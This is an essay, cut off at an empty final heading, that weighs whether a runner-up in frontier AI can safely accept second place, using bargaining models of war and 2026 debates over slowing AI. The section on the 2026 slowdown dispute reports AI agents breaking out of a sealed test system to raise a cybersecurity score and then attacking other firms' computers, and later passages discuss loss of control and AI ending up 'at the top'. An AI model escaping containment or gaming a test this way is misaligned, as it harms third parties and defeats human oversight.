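# Whether a state or company that falls behind in frontier AI can safely accept second place

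## What it means to be second in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these systems. The leader is the party with the most capable AI, and the runner-up is a party that is behind but still able to compete. Both terms apply to states as well as companies, because governments have come to see AI as a contest between nations. The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that America was in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

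Describing frontier AI as a race doesn't specify what the runner-up would lose. It could be market share or a country's ability to defend itself, and whether second place is safe to accept depends a good deal on which. People disagree about this partly because nobody yet knows some of the relevant facts, such as how far AI will advance, and partly because they use the same words for different things.

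### AGI, superintelligence and AI that builds AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The difference matters to a runner-up. A state has little to fear from being a year behind a rival with slightly better office software, but a rival with superintelligence might outthink its engineers, generals and diplomats all at once. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, a news explainer, describes superintelligence as a theoretical stage after AGI.

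US officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever "artificial intelligence" already covers in US law, a definition broad enough to include a program that recommends films. Only the narrower, technical meaning bears on second place.

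Recursive self-improvement is AI doing much of the work of building its successors, so that each advance speeds up the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was starting to happen across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced so much faster since the summer.

The same delay can leave a runner-up much further behind when research is accelerating than when its pace is steady. Suppose that the runner-up follows exactly the leader's path, six months later, and that AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level. After reaching that level, the leader spends the next six months moving at double speed. By the time the runner-up reaches it, the leader is ahead by what would once have been twelve months of work. The delay is still six months, but the gap in capabilities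 has doubled, and another doubling of speed would double it again. Real research may not follow this pattern, since a shortage of chips or of time to run experiments could limit its speed, but the example shows why people who expect recursive self-improvement worry about leads that look small.

### How large a lead is, how long it lasts and what it is good for

Trump said in late September that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, and perhaps a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The size of the lead depends on how it is measured. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that the scores of individual models leave out computing power, the cost of running the models and how easily businesses can adopt them. A country whose models score lower but cost much less may win users abroad while staying behind at the frontier.

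The importance of a lead depends on whether it lasts long enough for the leader to exploit it. The runner-up may be able to keep the lead short by fast following, which means staying close behind a leader by learning from, copying or buying what it has already developed. New missiles and factories take years to build by present methods, so an eight-month lead would end long before they were ready, unless AI also sped up construction. A cyberattack takes far less time to prepare, so a short lead might be enough.

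The leader then has to turn its better AI into military or economic power. When the rival has nuclear weapons, the military side involves two concepts from nuclear strategy. A secure second strike is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return, such as missile submarines hidden at sea. Counterforce is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, meant to prevent retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival would have to fear the leader's AI if it could find those submarines or cut them off from their commanders, but not if it only wrote better software, however far ahead it was on benchmarks.

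"Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. This is true only if the winner's lead is big enough, lasts long enough and gives the winner power over others. If any one of these conditions fails, the runner-up might be fairly safe.

### Four things a runner-up may want to keep

"Safe" can also mean several things, depending on what the runner-up wants to protect. Its most basic interest is physical survival, meaning that its people do not die in a war or a catastrophe. It also wants political independence, so that its government does not take instructions from the leader, and it wants prosperity. It may want a say in how AI is developed, including how careful the leader is and which uses of AI are off limits.

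A country can have some of these without the others. During the Cold War, Finland survived, governed itself at home and grew rich, but its leaders took care not to offend the Soviet Union in foreign policy. Whether that counts as safe depends on what one thinks a state is for. Writers on AI rivalry who call second place intolerable may think a state needs more of the four than those who call it bearable.

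A say in how AI is developed is probably the easiest thing to lose, since a rival can take it away without attacking anyone. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because leading lets them shape the rules and norms that govern the systems. Anyone who accepts this reasoning must expect whoever comes second to have less influence over those rules and norms. Kumari makes the same point about countries outside the contest. If access to chips and frontier models comes to depend on alliances, those countries may have to live with systems they had no part in designing.

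This loss can also threaten survival. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has named two great risks of AI, that one person or company ends up with too much power and that humans lose control of AI. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue their own ends and people can no longer correct or stop them. The effects would spread beyond the leader's borders, so even a runner-up with a strong army and a healthy economy would depend on how well the leader tests its systems. Without a say, it could do little to influence that testing.

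### Who is second, and by whose choice

For a nuclear-armed state such as China, the gravest danger of second place is that the leader's AI might one day make a counterforce attack on its nuclear arsenal look feasible. As long as the state can reliably retaliate after such an attack, its physical survival does not depend on keeping up in AI, though its independence, prosperity and influence might. A state without nuclear weapons lacks this protection and relies on allies, geography or the leader's good behaviour. Most such states build no frontier AI and have to buy or borrow it, so they are not runners-up.

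A company that falls behind faces different risks from a state. Nobody invades it, and courts protect its property from stronger competitors. It can lose customers, staff and investors, and eventually go out of business, which harms its owners but does not threaten the survival of a people. It also keeps some influence over its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how a company that adopts a responsible practice can lead competitors to do the same, because recruits and customers start to ask them for it. He adds that this still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

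The ranking of companies and the ranking of states can change independently. When one American laboratory overtakes another, the United States keeps its position. But if all the American laboratories slow down together, the country could fall behind even if their order stays the same. A company's choice can therefore do little harm to the company and a lot to its government, or the reverse.

How a party came to be second also matters. It may have chosen restraint, which means developing or releasing AI more slowly than it could. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, said in September that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that only withholds capabilities may look second to its customers while the AI it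 has developed internally is still the most advanced. A party can also show restraint without losing the lead. If it is a year ahead, it can give up several months and remain in front, provided that its rival does not speed up in the meantime.

A party that chooses to hold back keeps its chips and researchers. It can set conditions, check whether its rival meets them, and speed up again if the rival does not. Under recursive self-improvement this option may shrink quickly, because the gap the party would have to close grows while it waits. A party that has been overtaken cannot speed up, because it was already going as fast as it could. China is partly in this position because the United States restricts its access to the most advanced chips, so any gap between the two countries results partly from American policy as well as Chinese decisions.

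### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

Proposals to pause AI date back to at least 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. In 2026, people at the front of the field began to ask for a slowdown, and what they would lose by falling to second place became a practical question for them.

The trigger was an accident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of the sealed system in which the company was testing them. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, and once online they attacked other firms' computers and got into those of Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly others. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum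 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that it had 1,224 signatures and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They went to the government because, according to the letter as thezvi reprinted it, each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

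Axios called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The comparison assumes that holding back while a rival races is worse than both sides racing. But if second place is bearable, or a race is dangerous enough, holding back may be better, even for a party that is sure its rival will race. Much of the disagreement over slowing down is about which of these two outcomes is worse, and the answer may differ for a company and a state.

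Pressure on the laboratories to coordinate grew in September. On the 4th, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to do so in a letter, calling coordination probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). In his essay, published on the 12th, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

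Altman and Musk agreed publicly, and The Straits Times reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled support. Altman promised to bring in the evaluators and Musk replied in three words, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither man had endorsed the full plan.

Trump refused, answering on 13 September with his line about winning and calling the warnings a hoax the next day. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. He told them they were free to slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. That is good advice for a company that can safely come second, but Amodei argues for coordination because he believes that, beyond a certain point, coming second would be unsafe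 for both his company and his country.

The Chinese reaction was hostile for a different reason. Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and wanted to keep advanced chips out of China while the democracies slowed down. To Beijing, the caution he was proposing looked like a request that China stay second. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook" and a veiled attempt at containment.

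Chinese leader Xi Jinping was milder when he met Trump in Washington later that month. He said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another round of talks on risks and benefits by November, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. At the end of the visit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

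At the White House on 29 September, executives of several large AI companies signed an accord on monitoring, internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (Goel, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*). In November Amodei again rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He asked instead for US legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

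## What theories of rivalry say about being weaker without being attacked

Scholars of international relations studied the weaker of two rivals long before frontier AI existed. Most of them start from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority stands above states to make and enforce law. Nobody can enforce a stronger state's promise to a weaker one, so the weaker state has to judge in advance what the stronger one will want to do later. Companies can turn to courts, so these theories fit governments much better than AI companies.

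### How much power is enough

Realists explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, but they disagree about whether a state can ever have enough power. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago thinks it cannot. He argues that a state cannot know how large an advantage would keep it safe, or how strong its rivals will be in ten or twenty years, so its best protection is to become a hegemon, a state too strong for any other great power to challenge. "Only a misguided state would pass up an opportunity to become hegemon," he wrote, in a passage that Gowan quotes in *A Calculus of Power*. Scholars call this position offensive realism, and Mearsheimer has not softened it. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) describes competition between great powers as endemic, and the magazine India's World quotes his view that states in anarchy "have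 no choice but to compete".

If Mearsheimer is right, second place is unstable even in peacetime, because the leader will add to its lead when it can and the runner-up should try to overtake it. *The Best Defense*, in The National Interest, points out that he does not claim every state bids for hegemony all the time. A weak state may have to put up with its position for years. But in his theory it would be foolish to choose that position, and a state that practises restraint in AI while its rival does not may be choosing it.

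Kenneth Waltz started from the same assumptions but reached a milder conclusion. When one state grows too strong, others arm or form alliances against it, so a bid for dominance tends to defeat itself. E-International Relations summarises Waltz as saying that states are content once they have enough power to be secure. Second place is less dangerous under this theory, known as defensive realism, because a sensible leader will stop before it frightens everyone, and if it doesn't, other countries have a motive to side with the runner-up. It is less clear how much they could help against a lead in AI, since few countries build frontier AI and several weak programmes may not add up to a strong one.

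Charles Glaser went further in *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95), arguing that a state that can rely only on itself may still do best by cooperating. It might lose an arms race, and even a successful build-up can frighten a rival into becoming more dangerous. The second risk reflects the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them, and an outsider cannot easily see which the owner intends.

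In a reply to Glaser, Mearsheimer objected that Glaser's theory is normative and does not explain what states do. The objection matters to a runner-up, which gains little from a proof that a wise leader would stop if the actual leader is not wise. But Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, criticises Mearsheimer's own theory on economic grounds, including for treating national survival as an absolute goal. A government that treated survival this way would give up any amount of wealth for the smallest gain in safety, and no government does. If a state instead weighs survival against other goals, it can reasonably accept a slightly riskier second place because first place is too expensive or is dangerous to pursue.

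### When both sides gain and one gains more

A runner-up at peace can also profit from the leader's AI. It can buy the leader's services, sell to the leader's richer citizens and use medicines that the leader's systems discovered. Liberal institutionalists, who think international institutions help states cooperate, have usually assumed that a state cares mainly about its own gains and so considers a deal good if it ends up richer than before.

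Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy affects states' willingness to cooperate. States also have to worry about relative gains, meaning who gains more. Suppose a trade agreement would make the runner-up's economy 5 per cent larger and the leader's 10 per cent larger. The runner-up will sign if it cares only about its own income, but it may refuse if it fears that the leader will spend the extra wealth on weapons, and both countries then stay poorer.

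*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a simple game-theoretic model to show that the two camps need not disagree about what states want, as they had seemed to for a time. The same state, with the same preferences, may care a great deal about relative gains or hardly at all, depending on the constraints it faces. The most important constraint is whether a rival could use force without unacceptable losses. If it could, a state that gains less now may be defeated later. If war would be too damaging for anyone to start, a state can let its rival grow faster and still enjoy its own growth.

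So a runner-up cannot judge how worried to be from the size of the leader's gains. An AI boom that doubles the leader's income may be harmless, while a much smaller advance that makes it possible to attack with little loss would give the runner-up good reason to turn down even profitable deals. Relative gains matter most when there are only two serious contenders, and frontier AI is close to that case. With more contenders, a state that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind several others that accept.

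### The price of weakness in peacetime

War is expensive for the winner as well as the loser, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two rational governments would ever fight when they could agree in advance on roughly what war would give each of them and avoid the expense. In his example, two rivals are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

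Let the prize be worth 1, let p be one side's chance of winning a war over it, and let a and b be the harm war would do to that side and to its opponent. Fighting is worth p − a to the first side and 1 − p − b to the second. Both prefer a peaceful split to war whenever it gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Because a and b are positive, the range always exists, however unequal the two sides are, so a weak state does not have to expect an attack merely because it would lose.

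The weaker side does have to expect worse terms. If the odds in the $100 example move from even to 80–20, war is worth $60 to the stronger side and nothing to the weaker one, so the weaker side can hope for $40 at most. It has lost any chance of an equal share, even if no war is fought. In the model in Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, states use arms to deter or to take territory, but arms also influence how they settle the issues they dispute. A leader in AI could benefit in this way without openly threatening anybody, if both governments knew how a war would probably end.

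Powell (1996) found that the risk of war depends on the gap between what each side has and what it could expect to get by force. Earlier writers had disagreed about whether peace is safest when rivals are equal or when one is far ahead, and he found that neither answer holds in general. When what each side has roughly matches what it could get by force, neither would gain enough to make fighting worthwhile. A state that has been weak for a long time, and whose borders and influence already reflect it, may therefore be quite safe. A state has more to worry about if its borders and influence still reflect strength it is losing, because it will have to give something up or risk a fight.

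### When the balance is about to shift

All this assumes that a settlement will hold, but it may not if one side is about to become much stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future position, and the declining state would like to accept, but Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state dominates. This commitment problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

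To illustrate the trap, suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 1 a year for ten years. If they go to war, each loses 1 and the winner keeps the prize for the remaining years. If the runner-up fights at once, it has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4.

Suppose both governments know that after the first year the leader's AI will cut the runner-up's chance of winning a war to 0.2. With nine years of the prize left, the leader could then expect 9 × 0.8 − 1 = 6.2 from fighting. It will not settle for less, whatever it promised earlier, so the runner-up can get at most 2.8 of the nine. Even if the leader lets it have all of year one, waiting is worth at most 1 + 2.8 = 3.8 to the runner-up, so it fights now, which is worth 4.

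Fighting leaves both sides worse off, because the war destroys 2 of the 10 and an even split would have given each of them 5. The leader could sincerely offer that split in the first year, but the runner-up knows that nothing would force the leader to keep to it in the second.

If the runner-up's chance of winning a war falls only to 0.45, peace becomes possible. It could then expect 9 × 0.45 − 1 = 3.05 from a war in the second year, so the leader must leave it at least that much from then on to keep it from fighting. If the runner-up also gets the whole of year one, waiting is worth at least 4.05, slightly more than fighting immediately.

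Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule that fighting becomes unavoidable when the rising side's expected payoff from war jumps by more than peace would save. In the case where the runner-up's chance drops to 0.2, the leader's expected payoff from war jumps by 2.2, from 4 to 6.2, but peace saves only the 2 that the two sides together would lose by fighting.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the runner-up's chance still falls to 0.2, but in steps, to 0.4 in the second year, 0.3 in the third and 0.2 from the fourth. The leader can now let it have the whole prize for the first three years, while it is still fairly strong, and 2.4 of the remaining seven. The total is 5.4, compared with only 3.8 when the fall was sudden, and at no point would the leader do better by going to war. Concessions can therefore keep the runner-up from fighting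 if it weakens slowly, even if it ends up just as weak. This is why recursive self-improvement is a particular worry, since it could produce in a year or less a shift that might otherwise take a decade.

The declining state in Fearon's account "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, though it does not expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing military power. Fearon argues that even if Russia had never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and destabilized Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise not to do this, but nobody could have enforced the promise. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 had started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would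 back down, so fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

Several writers have applied the argument to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They argue that its adversaries would then most fear "trampling", an American attempt to end their survival as states. They also see a difficulty that Fearon's model sets aside by assuming that each government knows what the other wants and that this never changes. In practice, the leading state can get a new government, or the same government can change its mind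 once it finds that it can do as it likes. Even a rival that believes the promises of today's American leaders may doubt that their successors will feel bound by them.

Yet Patell and Guest think the danger is smaller than it appears, because no adversary can be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it to dominate others. The example only partly supports them. Suppose the runner-up thinks the leader's AI may turn out to be useless in war, leaving its own chance of winning at 0.5. If it expects the best terms the leader could be trusted to keep, it fights only when it is more than about 93 per cent sure that its chance will fall to 0.2. If it expects the leader to take everything it can, as Fearon's model assumes, it fights once it is about 19 per cent sure. Uncertainty therefore reduces the danger a great deal if the leader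 is known for leaving others a decent share, but otherwise only a little. How a leader could earn that reputation, or bind itself so that it does not need one, is a separate problem.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work the Political Violence at a Glance article discusses, argue that shifts in power big and fast enough to cause wars tend to come from deliberate investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. A rival that can see the investment may be able to deter it before it shifts the balance of power. Frontier AI fits this argument only partly, because data centres are hard to hide but a better training method can be stored on a few laptops.

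A related problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wished to avoid. A runner-up told to stop training its largest models would be in a similar position, because agreeing would also weaken its ability to refuse the next demand.

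Such demands don't usually lead to war, which may be the less comfortable finding for a runner-up. Powell (2006) describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the rising side slightly stronger and leads to another demand. As long as each step is small, the weaker side never fights, because giving in to each demand leaves it as well off as fighting would. It can end up with very little even though no single concession was worth a war. Fighting can break out if one concession, such as a mountain pass, would make the rising side's odds of winning jump rather than rise gradually. In Fearon's version a jump of any size can be enough, but Powell shows that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize, the jump has to be fairly big.

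Fear of a first strike can also undo a bargain. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Powell points out that the logic is the same as in preventive war, since a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the advantage of surprise. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to leave less room for agreement, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

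### When war costs more than the prize

Nuclear weapons affect how destructive a war would be far more than who would win it. Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military superiority loses most of its meaning once both sides have a secure second strike. The stronger side might destroy more, but it cannot protect its own cities. Waltz concluded that security had become cheap. As Craig (2025) describes his view, a country needs only enough surviving warheads to make an attack on it suicidal, and it gains little by matching a rival weapon for weapon.

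In the ten-year example, suppose war does damage worth 6 to each side instead of 1, while the runner-up's chance of winning still falls suddenly from 0.5 to 0.2. Fighting now is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to the runner-up, so it waits, even though it knows it will soon be much weaker. After the first year, a war would be worth 9 × 0.8 − 6 = 1.2 to the leader. The leader might therefore settle for as little as 1.2, which would leave the runner-up with 7.8. But the runner-up could also end up with nothing, because it would rather give up everything than fight. Its later share can therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 7.8, compared with 0.8 to 2.8 when war did less damage.

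Very costly war therefore weakens the link between capability and outcome. The leader's AI still improves its odds in a war that neither side would start, but those odds no longer determine who gets what. Jervis thought resolve would matter more, meaning which side cares more about the issue and will run a greater risk over it. A weaker state that cares deeply about an island off its coast may hold out against a stronger one that cares less. But the weaker side's possible share also goes down to zero, so a government that loses its nerve could concede almost everything without being attacked. Researchers have tested statistically whether states with nuclear superiority win such contests, and they disagree.

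Fearon points out that the cost of war in his model is relative to what the sides stand to win or lose, so the cost of 6 does not depend on the weapons alone. If the prize is worth 10 a year and the cost of war stays at 6, the runner-up can expect 44 from fighting at once and at most 34 from waiting, so fighting is again the better choice. A state that thought a rival's superintelligence would end its existence might see the stakes as this high. But a nuclear war could also end its existence, in which case the cost rises with the stakes and waiting is better. Attacking would therefore look sensible only if the state's fear of AI were extreme or its fear of nuclear retaliation had faded.

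Other realists doubt that nuclear weapons settle as much as Waltz believed. Park, writing about the conflicts of 2025, argues that stability at the nuclear level encourages limited conventional wars, because each side trusts the other not to escalate. A nuclear-armed runner-up might then be safe from conquest but still lose a war at sea. Deterrence also costs money every year. Powell (2006) quotes a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower feared that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Even the president of the stronger nuclear power could imagine that war might be better than paying for deterrence indefinitely.

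This argument depends on the second strike remaining secure. If AI took that security away, the cost of war to the leader would fall back towards 1 and the older calculation would apply again.

### What the model leaves out

Real governments, unlike those in the ten-year example, often do not know the odds, and Fearon thinks this is a second way rational states can end up at war. If each side in the $100 dispute is sure it would win, each demands at least $80 and no split can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because a state has reasons both to exaggerate its strength and to hide it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised, but it could not prove this without revealing how it planned to fight,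 so Russia refused to compromise.

AI seems likely to make rivals misjudge their relative strength more often. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival's hackers were already inside its systems. The rival could not reveal the intrusion beforehand to win concessions, because the victim would then shut the hackers out. A runner-up may therefore be weaker than it thinks, or may give way to a rival whose lead would have made no difference in a war.

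The model also represents each country as a single person. Powell (2006) shows what can happen if a country is instead made up of a ruling faction and an opposition, neither of which can commit to sharing power or wealth later. If victory would help the ruling faction stay in office, it may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of everything, even though the country as a whole loses. Similarly, an AI race could continue after it had stopped serving either nation if officials expected voters to punish them for coming second. A government whose public is tired of paying for the race, however, may accept terms that a strategist would refuse.

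Finally, the example has only two players, and one of them always ends up with the prize. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race has a third possible winner, the AI itself. A state with superintelligence might replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it heads, but if people lost control of the AI, the AI could end up at the top instead. Suppose that in the first version of the example, where war does little damage and the runner-up's chance drops to 0.2, the leader's sprint also carries a 30 per cent chance of a loss of control that leaves both sides with nothing after year one. The most that the runner-up can expect from waiting falls from 3.8 to 2.96. If a war would stop the sprint, the runner-up now has a stronger motive to start one, even against a leader it trusts completely. The leader also has a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on what its rival might do.

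## The view that second place cannot be made safe

In Fearon's bargaining model, the weaker side can hope for at most 1 − p + a of the prize, where p is the leader's chance of winning a war and a is the damage the war would do to the leader. Some AI developers and officials fear that superintelligence would push p to 1 and a to 0. The weaker side would then have nothing to bargain with and would survive only if the leader let it.

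The argument behind this fear has several steps, each building on the last. AI takes over the work of AI research, so a party that is slightly ahead improves faster and pulls away. The leader uses its better AI to design new weapons and run automated factories that build them in huge numbers. These weapons defeat every defence the runner-up has, including its nuclear deterrent, and the leader can then prevent the runner-up from ever recovering. Most of the conclusions people draw from this argument require only some of these steps.

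| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A lead of a few months is already dangerous | AI speeds up research so much that small gaps become large ones, or the first superintelligence can do decisive harm before anyone has built new weapons |
| The leader could conquer a state without nuclear weapons | Better AI quickly yields better weapons and the factories to make them |
| The leader could conquer a nuclear-armed state | The new weapons also prevent nuclear retaliation |
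| The runner-up could never recover | The runner-up lacks something it needs in order to follow, or the leader stops it by force |
| The leader would set the rules for AI | Other countries come to depend on the leader's systems, with or without new weapons |

Recursive self-improvement can widen a lead but does not make it permanent, since a runner-up that stays six months behind still reaches every level the leader does, six months later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the runner-up, for example by destroying its data centres, or if the runner-up runs short of something it needs, such as chips.

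### From Bostrom to Aschenbrenner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the definition that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Bostrom thought a great deal depended on how fast AI advanced. If it went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, two projects would probably not be making the jump at the same time, and the first would finish while everyone else still had ordinary AI. If the change took decades, several projects would probably develop side by side. He considered separately whether the winner would use its advantage to put the whole world under a single decision-maker.

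Many readers found the sudden jump unrealistic. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a leader might still pull far enough ahead to dominate if AI changed the world more gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed". He offered an improved version, but the case for domination without a sudden jump has been less secure than the original ever since.

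Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks lost. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

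The comparison assumes that AI speeds up the leader's research 10 to 15 times, enough to turn a two-year lead into 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months. A lead that short would need a speed-up of roughly 27 to 60 times to produce the same gap. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might still be enough, because the first superintelligences might disable older armed forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons.

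Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War doesn't show whether a technological lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent. To argue that it could, Aschenbrenner relies on technologies that do not exist yet: sensors that would find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that would sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories that would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He calls such an outcome likely but gives no engineering estimate for any of these systems, and whether they could disarm a nuclear power is disputed.

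His case for permanence is mainly about dictators. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but a ruler with perfectly obedient robots would not face that risk. He also considered a lead necessary for safety. A two-year lead would let American developers stop for six months to check a dangerous system, which they would not dare to do if they were only two months ahead. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful" because each side could gain so much by secretly breaking it.

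### How the 2024 forecasts look in 2026

Aschenbrenner expected AI to begin automating AI research, and Amodei says this is now happening across the industry. Aschenbrenner's forecast about Chinese chips has been less accurate so far. He thought China could probably make adequate chips in large numbers within a few years and then outbuild the United States in data centres and electricity. But according to an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

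Aschenbrenner also warned that China would steal American algorithms or the finished models. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) by sending American models millions of requests, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Chhabra thinks the American lead might be about 18 months without distillation, so copying answers may have had much the same effect as the theft Aschenbrenner feared.

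He expected, too, that the Chinese government would "wake up" to AGI and mobilise for it, although he allowed that incompetence or stifling regulation might hold China back. American observers still disagree about whether the government has mobilised. The US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 concluded that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China as trying to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government without aiming at AGI. A country could lead the world in that kind of AI without trying to build superintelligence. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so the military forecasts remain untested.

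### Amodei, Anthropic and American officials

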